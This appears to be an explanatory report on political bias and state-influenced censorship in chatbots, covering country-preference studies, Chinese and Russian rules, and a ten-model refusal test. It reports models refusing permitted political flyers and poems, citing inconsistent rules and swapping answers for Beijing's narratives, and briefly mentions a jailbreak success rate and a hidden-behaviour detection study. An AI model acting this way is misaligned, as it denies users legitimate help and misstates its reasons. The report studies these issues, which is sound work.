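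Bladon and Bent used a forced-choice measure. They described an incident between two countries and asked the model which one, A or B, had acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the other country blames a navigation error. They measured the probability that the model's next word would be "A" or "B" instead of waiting for a written answer.

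They repeated this for 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese, and swapped the order of the countries. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should name China as the more justified country and the other country as the less justified one. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this check reliably enough for the main analysis.

A score of 0 means that the model favours neither side, and a score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. In English, the Chinese developers' models scored as follows:

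| Model | Developer | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from nearly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. GLM and Baichuan also moved towards China, while all three Western models moved away from it. Bladon and Bent therefore conclude that six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's home country or region.

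That description slightly overstates the Western half of the result, because a model that becomes less favourable to China doesn't necessarily become more favourable to France or the United States. The sample is also small. If each direction were equally likely, a split of at least six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A second test, which accounts for the size of the shifts, gives a probability of 3.2%.

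The Chinese models also differ a lot from one another. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and Yi moved slightly further away from it. Having a Chinese developer doesn't automatically give a model a general preference for China, though it may affect answers about Taiwan.

Users might not notice Qwen's preference either. When Bladon and Bent let it explain its reasoning before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country, because it tended to choose whichever was listed second. The probabilities still favoured China, but much less strongly (+0.84).

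When the question was in French instead of English, the score for France from Mistral's chat model rose from −1.46 to +0.45. Bladon and Bent see this as an example of a model showing a bias towards its developer's country when questioned in the developer's language. But "A" and "B" together had only a 9% probability in English, compared with 60% in French, so the English score reflects a small part of what the model might have said. Five other chat models also favoured France in French, and Google's Gemma did so more strongly than Mistral (+0.57), so Mistral is unusual mainly for how much its score changed.

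Bladon and Bent deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the subjects that matter most for national-interest requirements. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The researchers trained a base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the internal activity of the chat version on harmless text. The two versions still differed sharply on the sensitive topics, while a pair of Llama 2 models did not. Post-training therefore probably changed how Qwen handles these topics, but the test can't show whether Alibaba intended the change.

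### Do the findings conflict?

The findings of Waight and colleagues contradict those of Bladon and Bent less than the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* suggests. In their Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues varied the training text and kept the post-training the same. Bladon and Bent did roughly the opposite, comparing models from the same family before and after post-training. Both studies found an effect, and neither result rules out the other.

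Waight and colleagues mostly measured how favourably a model describes a government in different languages, while Bladon and Bent measured which country it sides with in a hypothetical dispute. A model could describe the Communist Party more warmly in Chinese than in English and still side with Canada over China in both languages.

A base model's neutral score may also be misleading. The Llama models had some post-training before they answered any questions, so a lean from pre-training may become measurable only after a model has learned to answer them. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this possibility but think it fits Qwen less well.

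Their own figures suggest that training data may matter. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction only about 1.6% of the time. Post-training didn't significantly increase the effect of using Chinese overall. But Claude had translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the wording may have made the models' answers more favourable to China.

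In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) also found political leanings in base models on issues such as welfare and migration. For one model, OLMo 3, they had the data from several stages of training. Even before post-training, the positions in the model's answers correlated strongly with those in its training text (about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation rose to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training.

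The post-training data contained fewer political documents than the pre-training data, but they were more one-sided, with about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in pre-training. For OLMo 3, post-training seems to have strengthened a lean that already existed. The study covers only English, though, and a correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers.

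The simplest explanation that fits all these results is that pre-training gives a model somewhat different leanings in different languages, which post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse. How much each stage matters probably varies by subject. A company has little reason to train a model on who was right in an imaginary airspace dispute, but a Chinese company has a strong reason to train it on Taiwan.

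### How to isolate the effect of regulation

None of these studies isolates the effect of regulation, and neither does comparing Chinese with American models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that models from different countries differ in their training data, design and post-training as well as in the rules that apply to them.

The choice of models can also change the result. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusal rates between four Chinese and four American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. This 18.4-point difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

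Researchers got clearer results by changing one detail of a request at a time. They asked models for help with peaceful political activities in Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or invented cities. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government.

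These refusals fit the concern with "social mobilization" in China's rules. But a cautious company might restrict the same requests without a specific rule, perhaps by copying what Chinese social media platforms delete. Liu and colleagues say their experiment can't show why the models are sensitive to China or whether regulation is the cause. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that censorship was mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience, but the cause of that pattern is also unclear.

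A better test would compare models from the same companies before and after a rule changed, with foreign models from the same period as a control. For example, China's 2025 standard requires test questions in every language a service supports. If that requirement changed anything, Chinese models released since then should have become more restrictive in English, and the increase should be larger than in Chinese. Other improvements to the models would complicate the comparison, and some companies may have prepared before the standard took effect in November 2025.

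Researchers could also look for Chinese models that the rules don't cover because the developer doesn't offer them to the public. If a company made a public chatbot and an internal research model from the same base model, differences in their political answers would be stronger evidence of regulation's effect than differences between DeepSeek's answers and GPT's.

Researchers could measure how compliance changes a model by post-training two copies of the same base model, adding examples designed to pass China's tests to only one. They could then see whether the restrictions spread to other subjects and languages. But they wouldn't know what companies would have done without the law. For that, they would need evidence from inside the companies, such as instructions to the people who rate answers.

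Russia may soon provide another opportunity to test the effect of regulation, because developers there can choose whether to apply for sovereign or national status. Researchers could compare how the answers of applicants and non-applicants change, though companies that apply may already be closer to the government. They would need to start recording answers from GigaChat and Alice AI before the rules take effect in March 2027, because the current versions may not remain available.

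## What happens when one model serves countries with conflicting demands?

No single answer about a disputed territory will satisfy every government that claims it. A company can vary the answer by country, give everyone the same one, refuse to answer or stay out of a market. OpenAI has published rules on how far it will adapt ChatGPT to a country. But a test of ten commercial models suggests that limits on political speech also affect users in countries that don't impose them, and open-weight models can bring such limits into products that the models' developers never see.

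### Two claims to Arunachal Pradesh

India governs Arunachal Pradesh as one of its states, and China claims most of it under the name Zangnan. In August 2026 China's foreign ministry said it didn't recognise the "so-called Arunachal Pradesh". India replied the next day that the state was an "inalienable and integral part of India", according to the Indian news site The Wire. China also publishes its own names for places there. When India objected to a sixth batch in April, the ministry said the names were a matter of Chinese sovereignty, as Mo (2026) reported in *China calls naming of places in Zangnan sovereign matter*.

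Suppose a Chinese company offers its chatbot in both countries, and a user asks which country Arunachal Pradesh belongs to:

| Answer | Under India's rules | Under China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| It is an Indian state | Acceptable | Probably counts as undermining national unity |
| It is Chinese territory called Zangnan | Could count as questioning India's frontiers or threatening its sovereignty | Acceptable |
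| India governs it and China claims most of it | Uncertain as text; a published map that departs from the official one is illegal | Probably a violation, because it treats China's claim as open to dispute |
| A refusal | Probably legal, though it may anger politicians | Passes as a must-refuse question; counts against the model as a must-answer one |
| India's position in India, China's in China | Acceptable in India | Acceptable in China |

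The entries for China are inferences, because its standard doesn't mention Arunachal Pradesh any more than it mentions Taiwan.

Only the last answer fits both sets of rules, and it works only if each government ignores what the chatbot tells people in the other country. A Chinese company that told Indian users that the state belonged to India would be taking a risk at home. DeepSeek apparently didn't take that risk, since the chatbot that Padavi complained about in India's parliament refused to answer the question.

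American developers have an easier choice in this case, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. But they do face conflicting demands over Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim.

### The United Nations map

Describing a dispute without taking a side can also cause offence. On 1 July 2026 the United Nations published a world map with separate Indian and Chinese lines around Arunachal Pradesh and around Aksai Chin, a plateau that China controls and India claims. The map labels Arunachal Pradesh's southern boundary with the Indian state of Assam a "Chinese Line", according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Map Sparks Row Over Arunachal, Aksai Chin Claim Lines* (2026).

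Indian media covered the map in early September. A spokesman for India's governing party called it "extremely objectionable", and a former police chief of Jammu and Kashmir wanted India to file a protest at the UN, according to IANS's *'Won't be tolerated, UN should take note'* (2026). They objected to the map showing the regions as separate from India at all, not to where it put China's line. A chatbot that explains both claims does much the same thing in words, so it could draw the same complaint.

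A day before the Deccan Chronicle report, an Indian foreign ministry spokesman said that India's territory, including Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh, had to appear as it does on India's official map and that any inaccurate depiction was "unacceptable", according to The Wire. He didn't name Arunachal Pradesh. But the official map puts Aksai Chin in Ladakh, so his statement implicitly covers one of the two regions.

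The spokesman was responding to a UN General Assembly resolution that encourages world maps showing the continents at their true relative sizes. The Assembly had adopted it on 4 September by 164 votes to 1, with six abstentions. Togo, which introduced the resolution, said it had no bearing on any boundary. India voted for it but stressed that it wasn't endorsing a particular map.

Ukraine abstained because maps associated with the resolution's recommended projection depicted Russian-occupied land in a way it found "wholly unacceptable". Serbia also abstained over political maps, and Pakistan, Cyprus and the Philippines added statements to protect their own claims. A developer therefore can't get a neutral default just by copying the UN's.

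A chatbot can explain who governs a disputed territory, who claims it and since when, while a map has room for little more than a dotted line and a footnote. This explanation would help a user who wants to understand the dispute, but it probably wouldn't satisfy an official who is offended by the answer.

### Changing the answer at the border

Online map companies have dealt with this problem for years, often by showing different borders depending on the viewer's country. Google at one time showed Arunachal Pradesh inside India on its Indian site, inside China on its Chinese site, and with dashed lines elsewhere. In 2019, Apple began showing Crimea as Russian to map users in Russia after pressure from Russian lawmakers.

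Social networks do something similar when they block a post only in the country where it is illegal. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes this as a less restrictive way to comply with such laws, because people elsewhere can still see the post.

Localisation lets a company stay in both markets, but it leaves users less informed. Somebody in Delhi who sees a solid line has no reason to suspect that there is a dispute, or that a viewer in another country sees a different line.

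A chatbot is also much harder to localise than a map. A map has a limited number of disputed borders, and the company can draw each version in advance. But people can ask a chatbot about Arunachal Pradesh in countless ways, and the subject also comes up in tasks that have nothing to do with borders. For example, an Indian user might ask for a translation of a Chinese news report that calls the region Zangnan. Replacing the name would mistranslate the report, but keeping it would give an Indian user China's version.

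The company also has to decide which country a user belongs to. An Indian student in Beijing has an Indian account and a Chinese location, and a Hindi speaker may live in Dubai. If another business has built a product on the model, the company may know where that business is but not where its customers are.

Giving everyone the same answer avoids these problems. The obvious choice is an accurate description of the dispute, which users can compare across countries. But this answer probably breaks China's rules and might annoy India's government, so the company could get in trouble with both.

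Refusing to answer in every country is easy and carries little legal risk outside China. But it means a student in Kenya who asks where Arunachal Pradesh is gets no answer because India and China dispute the territory.

The last option is to leave the country. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and gave up most of that market. A company that leaves no longer has to enforce the government's rules, but people there have to rely on local services that enforce them.

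### What companies say about localisation

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) says that localisation may affect ChatGPT's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, and to identify anything added. The first pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, draws on the local curriculum and teaching methods.

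The policy rests on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a longer document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, localisation may not override any binding principle "except as it relates to legal compliance". That exception matters a great deal because many national-interest requirements are laws. OpenAI has also promised not to use system messages, its term for its own hidden instructions, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

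Under the February policy, ChatGPT couldn't tell Indian users that Arunachal Pradesh is undisputed, because that would change the balance of facts. If Indian law required it to leave out China's claim, it could do so with a notice. But a notice that ChatGPT has removed information about a territorial claim would reveal that the claim exists, which may be what the government wanted to avoid. It isn't clear what OpenAI would do if a government objected to the notice as well.

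OpenAI's strictest promises cover only the products it offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to, so a company could build an Indian travel app on GPT and instruct it to give only India's position.

A version of a model made for one country's government may fall into the same gap. On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working on one for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 is an AI company chaired by the UAE president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the country's government. It was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project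 said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

The public in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. So the plan doesn't clearly conflict with OpenAI's promises to consumers. Some broader rules, including a ban on using models for manipulation, apply to every version, but it is open to interpretation whether a chatbot that presents the monarchy's view to civil servants is manipulating them.

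Albergotti explains that OpenAI adapts an existing model for each country through post-training, because training a new one each time would cost too much. The results are less predictable than a social network's filter, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and users can sometimes get around its restrictions.

Other companies' published principles are more general. According to the Oversight Board, Google's AI principles and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude both mention human rights, Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and xAI aims to "maximize" users' control. All three companies, along with DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI, tell users not to break local laws. These principles can conflict. For example, writing a flyer that criticises the king of Thailand for a user would respect free expression but not Thai law.

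### Ten models and ten countries

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested how models respond to requests like that. It sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests concerned five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place the board chose four targets, such as a named leader, an office, a ruling party and the government as a whole. It repeated every request five times and got 13,524 responses.

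All the requests were in English and came from Australia, which wasn't one of the ten places. They went through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, mostly on computers in the United States, and the board switched off the services' extra content filters. Software labeled each response as a refusal or an answer, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample.

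The main result comes from two of the seven requests, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 34% of these requests when the target was in a restrictive country and 14% when it was in a permissive one. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be between 2.8 and 27.

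The averages hide very large differences between models. These are the rates for eight of them:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

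Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behaved quite differently, so Google can't have applied one consistent rule about foreign leaders to both. GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests regardless of the country, which looks more like general caution about political material.

Several models treated some leaders differently from others. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote flyers against Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping, wrote only three of the five flyers against Japan's then prime minister. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five flyers against the king of Cambodia but wrote all five against Turkey's President Erdogan, even though Turkey was one of the restrictive countries.

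### Refusals that cite foreign law

Some refusals cited another country's law. Gemini 3 Pro replied that it couldn't criticise the king of Thailand or break "lèse-majesté laws", which ban insulting a monarch. Llama 4 Maverick declined to write a flyer against Xi partly because such material could be illegal in China.

In other refusals, the models cited rules that they didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes replied that it didn't write such flyers about any political leader, though it had written them about Trump. The board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused. The mention of Thai law shows that Google's model has learned to associate the king with that law, but it doesn't show that Google told the model to obey the law in Australia.

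The board calls the overall pattern "censorship by proxy" because users face speech limits that their own country doesn't have. In its example, a person in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia gets less help from a chatbot than someone protesting against the US government.

The wording of the requests makes this example less certain. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, such as Thailand. A model could reasonably infer that somebody would hand out the flyer in Thailand, where insulting the king can lead to years in prison. The Australian address probably made no difference, since a model doesn't normally receive the sender's location. The limerick request didn't mention a protest or imply that anyone would use the poem in Thailand, so refusals to write limericks are better evidence of censorship by proxy, though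 models refused limericks less often than flyers.

The safety concern also shows up in the models' opinions. When asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, models were more likely to answer "no" about restrictive countries. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 133 of the 232 "no" answers about restrictive countries (57%), compared with 18 of 145 (12%) about permissive places. A warning about arrest could be useful to somebody in Bangkok, but the risk of arrest doesn't mean that people there lack good reasons to protest.

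Taiwan doesn't fit the board's explanation well. It has strong protections for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. Taiwanese law can't explain these differences. The models may have treated anything connected to the dispute with China as sensitive, which would be closer to a national-interest limit than to a law against insulting leaders. The study didn't test that possibility.

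The laws made no significant difference to how often models refused requests that mentioned violence, which was more than 90% of the time in both groups. They also did not affect how often models refused to give a political opinion, which was 41% of the time in both groups.

### What caused the refusals?

The study doesn't establish a cause because the board measured only the models' outputs. The board lists training data, companies' caution about legal risk, and side effects of post-training as possible causes, and it suspects that the more consistent refusals come from post-training. Suzor, one of the board members behind the study, writes in the article *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

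Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Meta funds the Oversight Board through an independent trust, but the board says Meta had no role in the research and that it tested Meta's model the same way as the others. The high refusal rate it published for Llama is some evidence of that.

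The board also sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK to find out whether governments had asked companies to change their models' answers. It asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or models' responses, or had asked companies to produce or withhold particular information or to promote or avoid particular views (Asare-Kyei, 2026, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*).

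None of the 16 provided the information. South Africa's communications department never formally replied. Most of the others said they had no such information or no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding any, and cited national security among its reasons. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and refused again on appeal.

This doesn't prove that governments make no such requests, because much of the pressure may leave no formal record. Officials can complain on social media, for example, without filing a request. India's IT ministry was among the agencies that reported having no information or policy, yet in 2024 its junior minister accused Gemini on social media of breaking the law with an answer about the prime minister.

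The companies' own reports have a similar gap. Asare-Kyei writes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government demands for user data they receive and how many they comply with. OpenAI also publishes a policy on government requests to remove or restrict content, under which it may tell users about a request. But there is almost no public information on what governments ask for. The board wants companies to disclose requests that affect a model's output and to tell users when a law has shaped an answer and which country's law it is. OpenAI has promised part of this, at least for cases where the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out.

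### Limits inside open-weight models

A developer that publishes an open-weight model can't control where people use it, but the model keeps what it learned in post-training. In the board's study, Google's cloud service hosted the two DeepSeek models and Llama 4 Maverick, and all three still refused 30–35% of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries. The service's extra filters were off, so the refusals most likely came from the models themselves. Llama's result shows that an American open-weight model can refuse such requests too.

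In one case, DeepSeek-V3 refused to write a flyer against the Saudi government, partly because this might break norms on "interference in sovereign states". CEIAS points out that non-interference has been a principle of Chinese diplomacy since 1954. A single refusal is weak evidence of where the phrase came from, but CEIAS found similar language much more widely.

In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. It accessed them through OpenRouter, an intermediary that many software developers use. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon began discussing the Chinese Communist Party's leadership. When the question was "What is [country]'s policy regarding Taiwan?", content about China largely replaced the answer in 86% of responses from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 81% from DeepSeek V3.2, 75% from Kimi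 and 42% from Zhipu's GLM-5.

Excluding questions about Taiwan itself, this happened in 551 of 5,760 responses, or about one in ten. These responses were concentrated in subjects such as human rights, political opposition and foreign policy, while questions about food, geography and education got normal answers. A business that tested one of these models with everyday questions could easily miss the problem. For Taiwan, though, even a question about the national cuisine led Qwen to state first that the island is an inalienable part of China.

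CEIAS acknowledges limits to its test. A language model, Claude, scored the answers, and CEIAS asked each model every question only once in each language. OpenRouter passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. But another study that CEIAS cites found censorship in a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that researchers ran themselves, so the hosts can't be responsible for all of it.

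The effects may extend beyond political answers. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. According to CEIAS, politically sensitive context, such as a statement that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe security flaws by up to 50%. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a model that has learned to avoid the subject of Tibet might do worse work when the word appears.

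Regional models can pass such limits on to people who have never heard of the original developer. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. Its intended users include Vietnamese and Filipino speakers, whose governments dispute parts of the South China Sea with China. Training a model on more Vietnamese or Filipino text improves its command of the language and may also shift its political positions, but it doesn't specifically target what Alibaba taught the model about territory. Only tests in those languages could show whether SEA-LION favours China's position on the islands.

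Further training can remove many of these limits if it targets them. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects that China censors, and published the result as an open-weight model called R1 1776. By Perplexity's own assessment, the new version answered questions about these subjects and was about as good at reasoning as before. The retraining depended on experts knowing which subjects to include, so a restriction on a subject that nobody listed could have survived.

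A model that has been modified to answer can still be biased. The modified copy of Qwen that Ko tested leaned slightly towards Beijing in Simplified Chinese until a system prompt specified how to describe Taiwan. A business that builds on Qwen can add such a prompt, but a prompt about Taiwan probably won't help with the Paracels, so the business has to think of every dispute that matters to its customers.

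A company choosing a model would also have to test it in each language separately. On the ten most sensitive topics in CEIAS's test, GLM-5 gave answers dominated by China only 8% of the time in English, but 62% of the time in Mandarin. Qwen's rate was about 14% in both languages. A company in Singapore that tested GLM-5 only in English might think the model was fairly neutral, even though its Mandarin-speaking customers would get China-dominated answers on these topics far more often.

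## Does calling these requirements "safety" hide political choices?

A company that can't test a model on every dispute in every language may rely on someone else's safety assessment, and some of these assessments include political judgements. Governments publish most of the rules behind these assessments, so a careful reader can find the political parts. But a buyer who sees only the word "safe" or a single score can't tell how much of the assessment concerns crime or hacking and how much concerns a government's reputation.

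### One score for different harms

The problem is clearest in China's standard, which has a single pass rate for all 31 risks. Suppose two chatbots each give 930 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions. Of the first chatbot's 70 failures, 60 encourage self-harm or reveal somebody's personal details, and 10 criticise the government. For the second chatbot, the numbers are reversed. Both score 93%, although most parents would much rather give their child the second one. The score doesn't show this difference, though the company can see it when it reviews the answers.

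The Oversight Board would probably not count most of the second chatbot's failures as failures. It holds that international human rights law strongly protects political expression and is incompatible with laws against criticising the authorities. On this view, the pass rate counts legitimate speech as a product defect.

Foreign buyers could also think a pass only covers protection against hackers, because the standard's official English title refers to "basic security requirements". The standard does cover some of this. According to CSET's translation, providers have to check their models for backdoors, fix vulnerabilities in open-source components and separate the systems that train a model from those that run it. But a pass would also mean that the model mostly avoids what China regards as separatism. No case of a buyer making this mistake seems to have been reported.

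Many users would never see a certificate. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in them. The agency warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing where its model came from, and it considers this a gap in the EU's AI Act.

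In Russia, the values check could make official approval a statement about loyalty. A Russian hospital that bought an approved model would get both a data-security guarantee and a political one.

### American evaluations

The American government also reports models' political answers alongside their security flaws. In announcing its DeepSeek tests, NIST says that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions), the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST then reports that DeepSeek's models repeated more Chinese Communist Party narratives than the American models did. It concludes that security shortcomings and censorship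 may both pose a risk to national security.

*The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek a political attack disguised as science. Its author, Hartford, develops open models with few restrictions, so he has an interest in the argument. He accepts that DeepSeek's models sometimes repeat Beijing's views, but he says this is to be expected given Chinese training data and censorship laws, and is not a security vulnerability. He also objects that NIST didn't test American models for American bias.

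Hartford's second objection is hard to answer, because NIST measured every model against one government's narratives. His first is less convincing, because CrowdStrike's results on code for use in Tibet suggest that political training may sometimes affect security. He is also wrong that NIST compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since the comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss.

NIST at least reports each result separately and sets no overall pass mark. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official, proposes a single pass-or-fail American standard for trustworthy models, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". A model that passed would count as safe, whether American or foreign.

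Such a standard would have a political condition much like China's, but in reverse. A model could fail that part of the test for repeating Beijing's claims about Taiwan, but not for repeating Washington's claims about Iran. The standard would be voluntary at first, though the article expresses hope that federal buyers would eventually require it. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive unclassified information also began as voluntary and is now a condition of defence contracts.

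The article also claims that CAISI has found that ideological alignment deepens with every new Chinese model, but CAISI's published results don't show this. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model. CAISI's later reports contain no political test, and neither does its joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

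### Neutrality with a government as judge

The words "neutral" and "accurate" can hide political choices just as "safe" can. Under the FTC's proposal, federal officials would decide which undisclosed choices count as ideological.

Groups with very different politics object to the FTC's "ideological bias" proposal. The Washington Legal Foundation generally favours business and limited government. A lawyer quoted in its *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) says the constitution forbids the FTC from acting as the "Federal Truth Commission". On the left, Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026) calls the proposal an attempt to police speech that the Trump administration disagrees with.

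Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) imagine the same policy for newspapers. Few Americans would call it consumer protection if an agency announced that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer.

The three groups also point out whose ideology the government is targeting. The 2025 executive order on "woke AI" lists five ideas as objectionable, including unconscious bias and systemic racism, and the FTC's draft warns of companies that pursue "so-called 'equity'". A later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The groups are less worried about the order's rules for federal purchases, because a government can generally choose which speech it adopts as its own.

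The example of discrimination shows how much the labels depend on who applies them. Training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers makes it safer under China's standard but could count as deception under the FTC proposal that Rozen and Godoy reported on.

Defenders of the FTC's proposal can reply that it doesn't ban any opinion. The law firm BCLP (2026) reads it as emphasising disclosure rather than prohibiting conduct. That is a real difference from China, where labelling a chatbot that promotes separatism doesn't make it lawful.

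There is also some doubt about how common the problem is. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. He contrasts them with the Oversight Board's measurements of refusals, which he thinks deserve more attention.

### The case for the governments

The simplest defence of the "safety" label is that the political choices aren't hidden. China's standards committee posted the full text of the standard on its website, including the entry on the national image. Anyone can also read India's map law or Russia's list of traditional values.

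However, the keyword lists that CEIAS describes are not public, so the published categories don't show exactly what is covered. A user in Shanghai can learn that harming the national image is forbidden, but not whether a particular question about the 1959–61 famine is on one of those lists.

Governments also have real interests to protect. Putin argues that foreign models can impose foreign values on millions of people, and the Just Security article makes a similar argument about Chinese models. Waight and colleagues' findings on state media give this concern some support. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, state outlets also have an advantage in reaching training data because they rarely put their articles behind a paywall.

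Border disputes can be deadly too. At least 24 Indian and Chinese soldiers died in a clash in the Galwan Valley in 2020. A government might reasonably want to stop a chatbot from calling for attacks across the border or inventing a massacre during a crisis. Even the Oversight Board, which defends political speech, thinks companies should remove content that incites violence.

This justifies much narrower rules than those governments have written. India's map offence applies even when no one is likely to get hurt, and China's rule on the national image isn't limited to lies or threats. No chatbot's description of a border appears to have led to violence. Concern about manipulation is a reason to test models for every government's propaganda, including that of the government doing the testing.

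Another reply is that every developer makes value judgements too. Public Knowledge and its co-authors themselves argue that no stage of a model's development is purely factual. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% for political even-handedness (Fortune, 2026), but Anthropic designed the evaluation. If somebody has to choose a model's values, an elected government may seem to have a better claim than a company in San Francisco.

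This argument has some merit, especially where a few companies dominate the market. But a person who dislikes Claude's caution can use Grok, while a rule that covers every public chatbot in a country leaves users with only foreign alternatives. A government can also punish a company for disagreeing. For that reason, the three groups accept developers' choices as protected speech but object to officials overriding them.

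Finally, no description of a disputed border will seem neutral to everyone, as the Indian reaction to the UN's world map showed. A developer that describes both claims has therefore made a choice that some governments reject.

But some answers are more informative than others, and an answer that offends two governments can still be more accurate than one that pleases either of them. "India governs Arunachal Pradesh and China claims most of it" is true, and a reader can check both parts. "Arunachal Pradesh is Chinese territory" leaves out that India governs it.

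### Four tests

Four questions can help separate preventing harm from enforcing political alignment.

If a requirement is about safety, it should be possible to describe who would get hurt and explain how an answer could harm them. The victims don't have to be named individuals, since instructions for a biological weapon endanger anyone nearby. A rule against revealing home addresses easily meets this test, but a rule that protects a country's image has no obvious victims except officials who would prefer less criticism.

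One way to check whether a rule favors a particular country is to ask whether it would work the same way if the countries changed places. The ban on discrimination by nationality in China's standard passes this test, since it would cover an insult to Japanese people as well as one to Chinese people, but the standard's entry on the national image fails because it protects only China's. Passing isn't enough, because a ban on mocking any head of state would treat all countries equally and still stop people from mocking their own.

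Publishing a law in an official gazette makes its rules public, but few chatbot users will read them there. Users are better informed if the chatbot tells them when it has changed or withheld an answer because of a rule.

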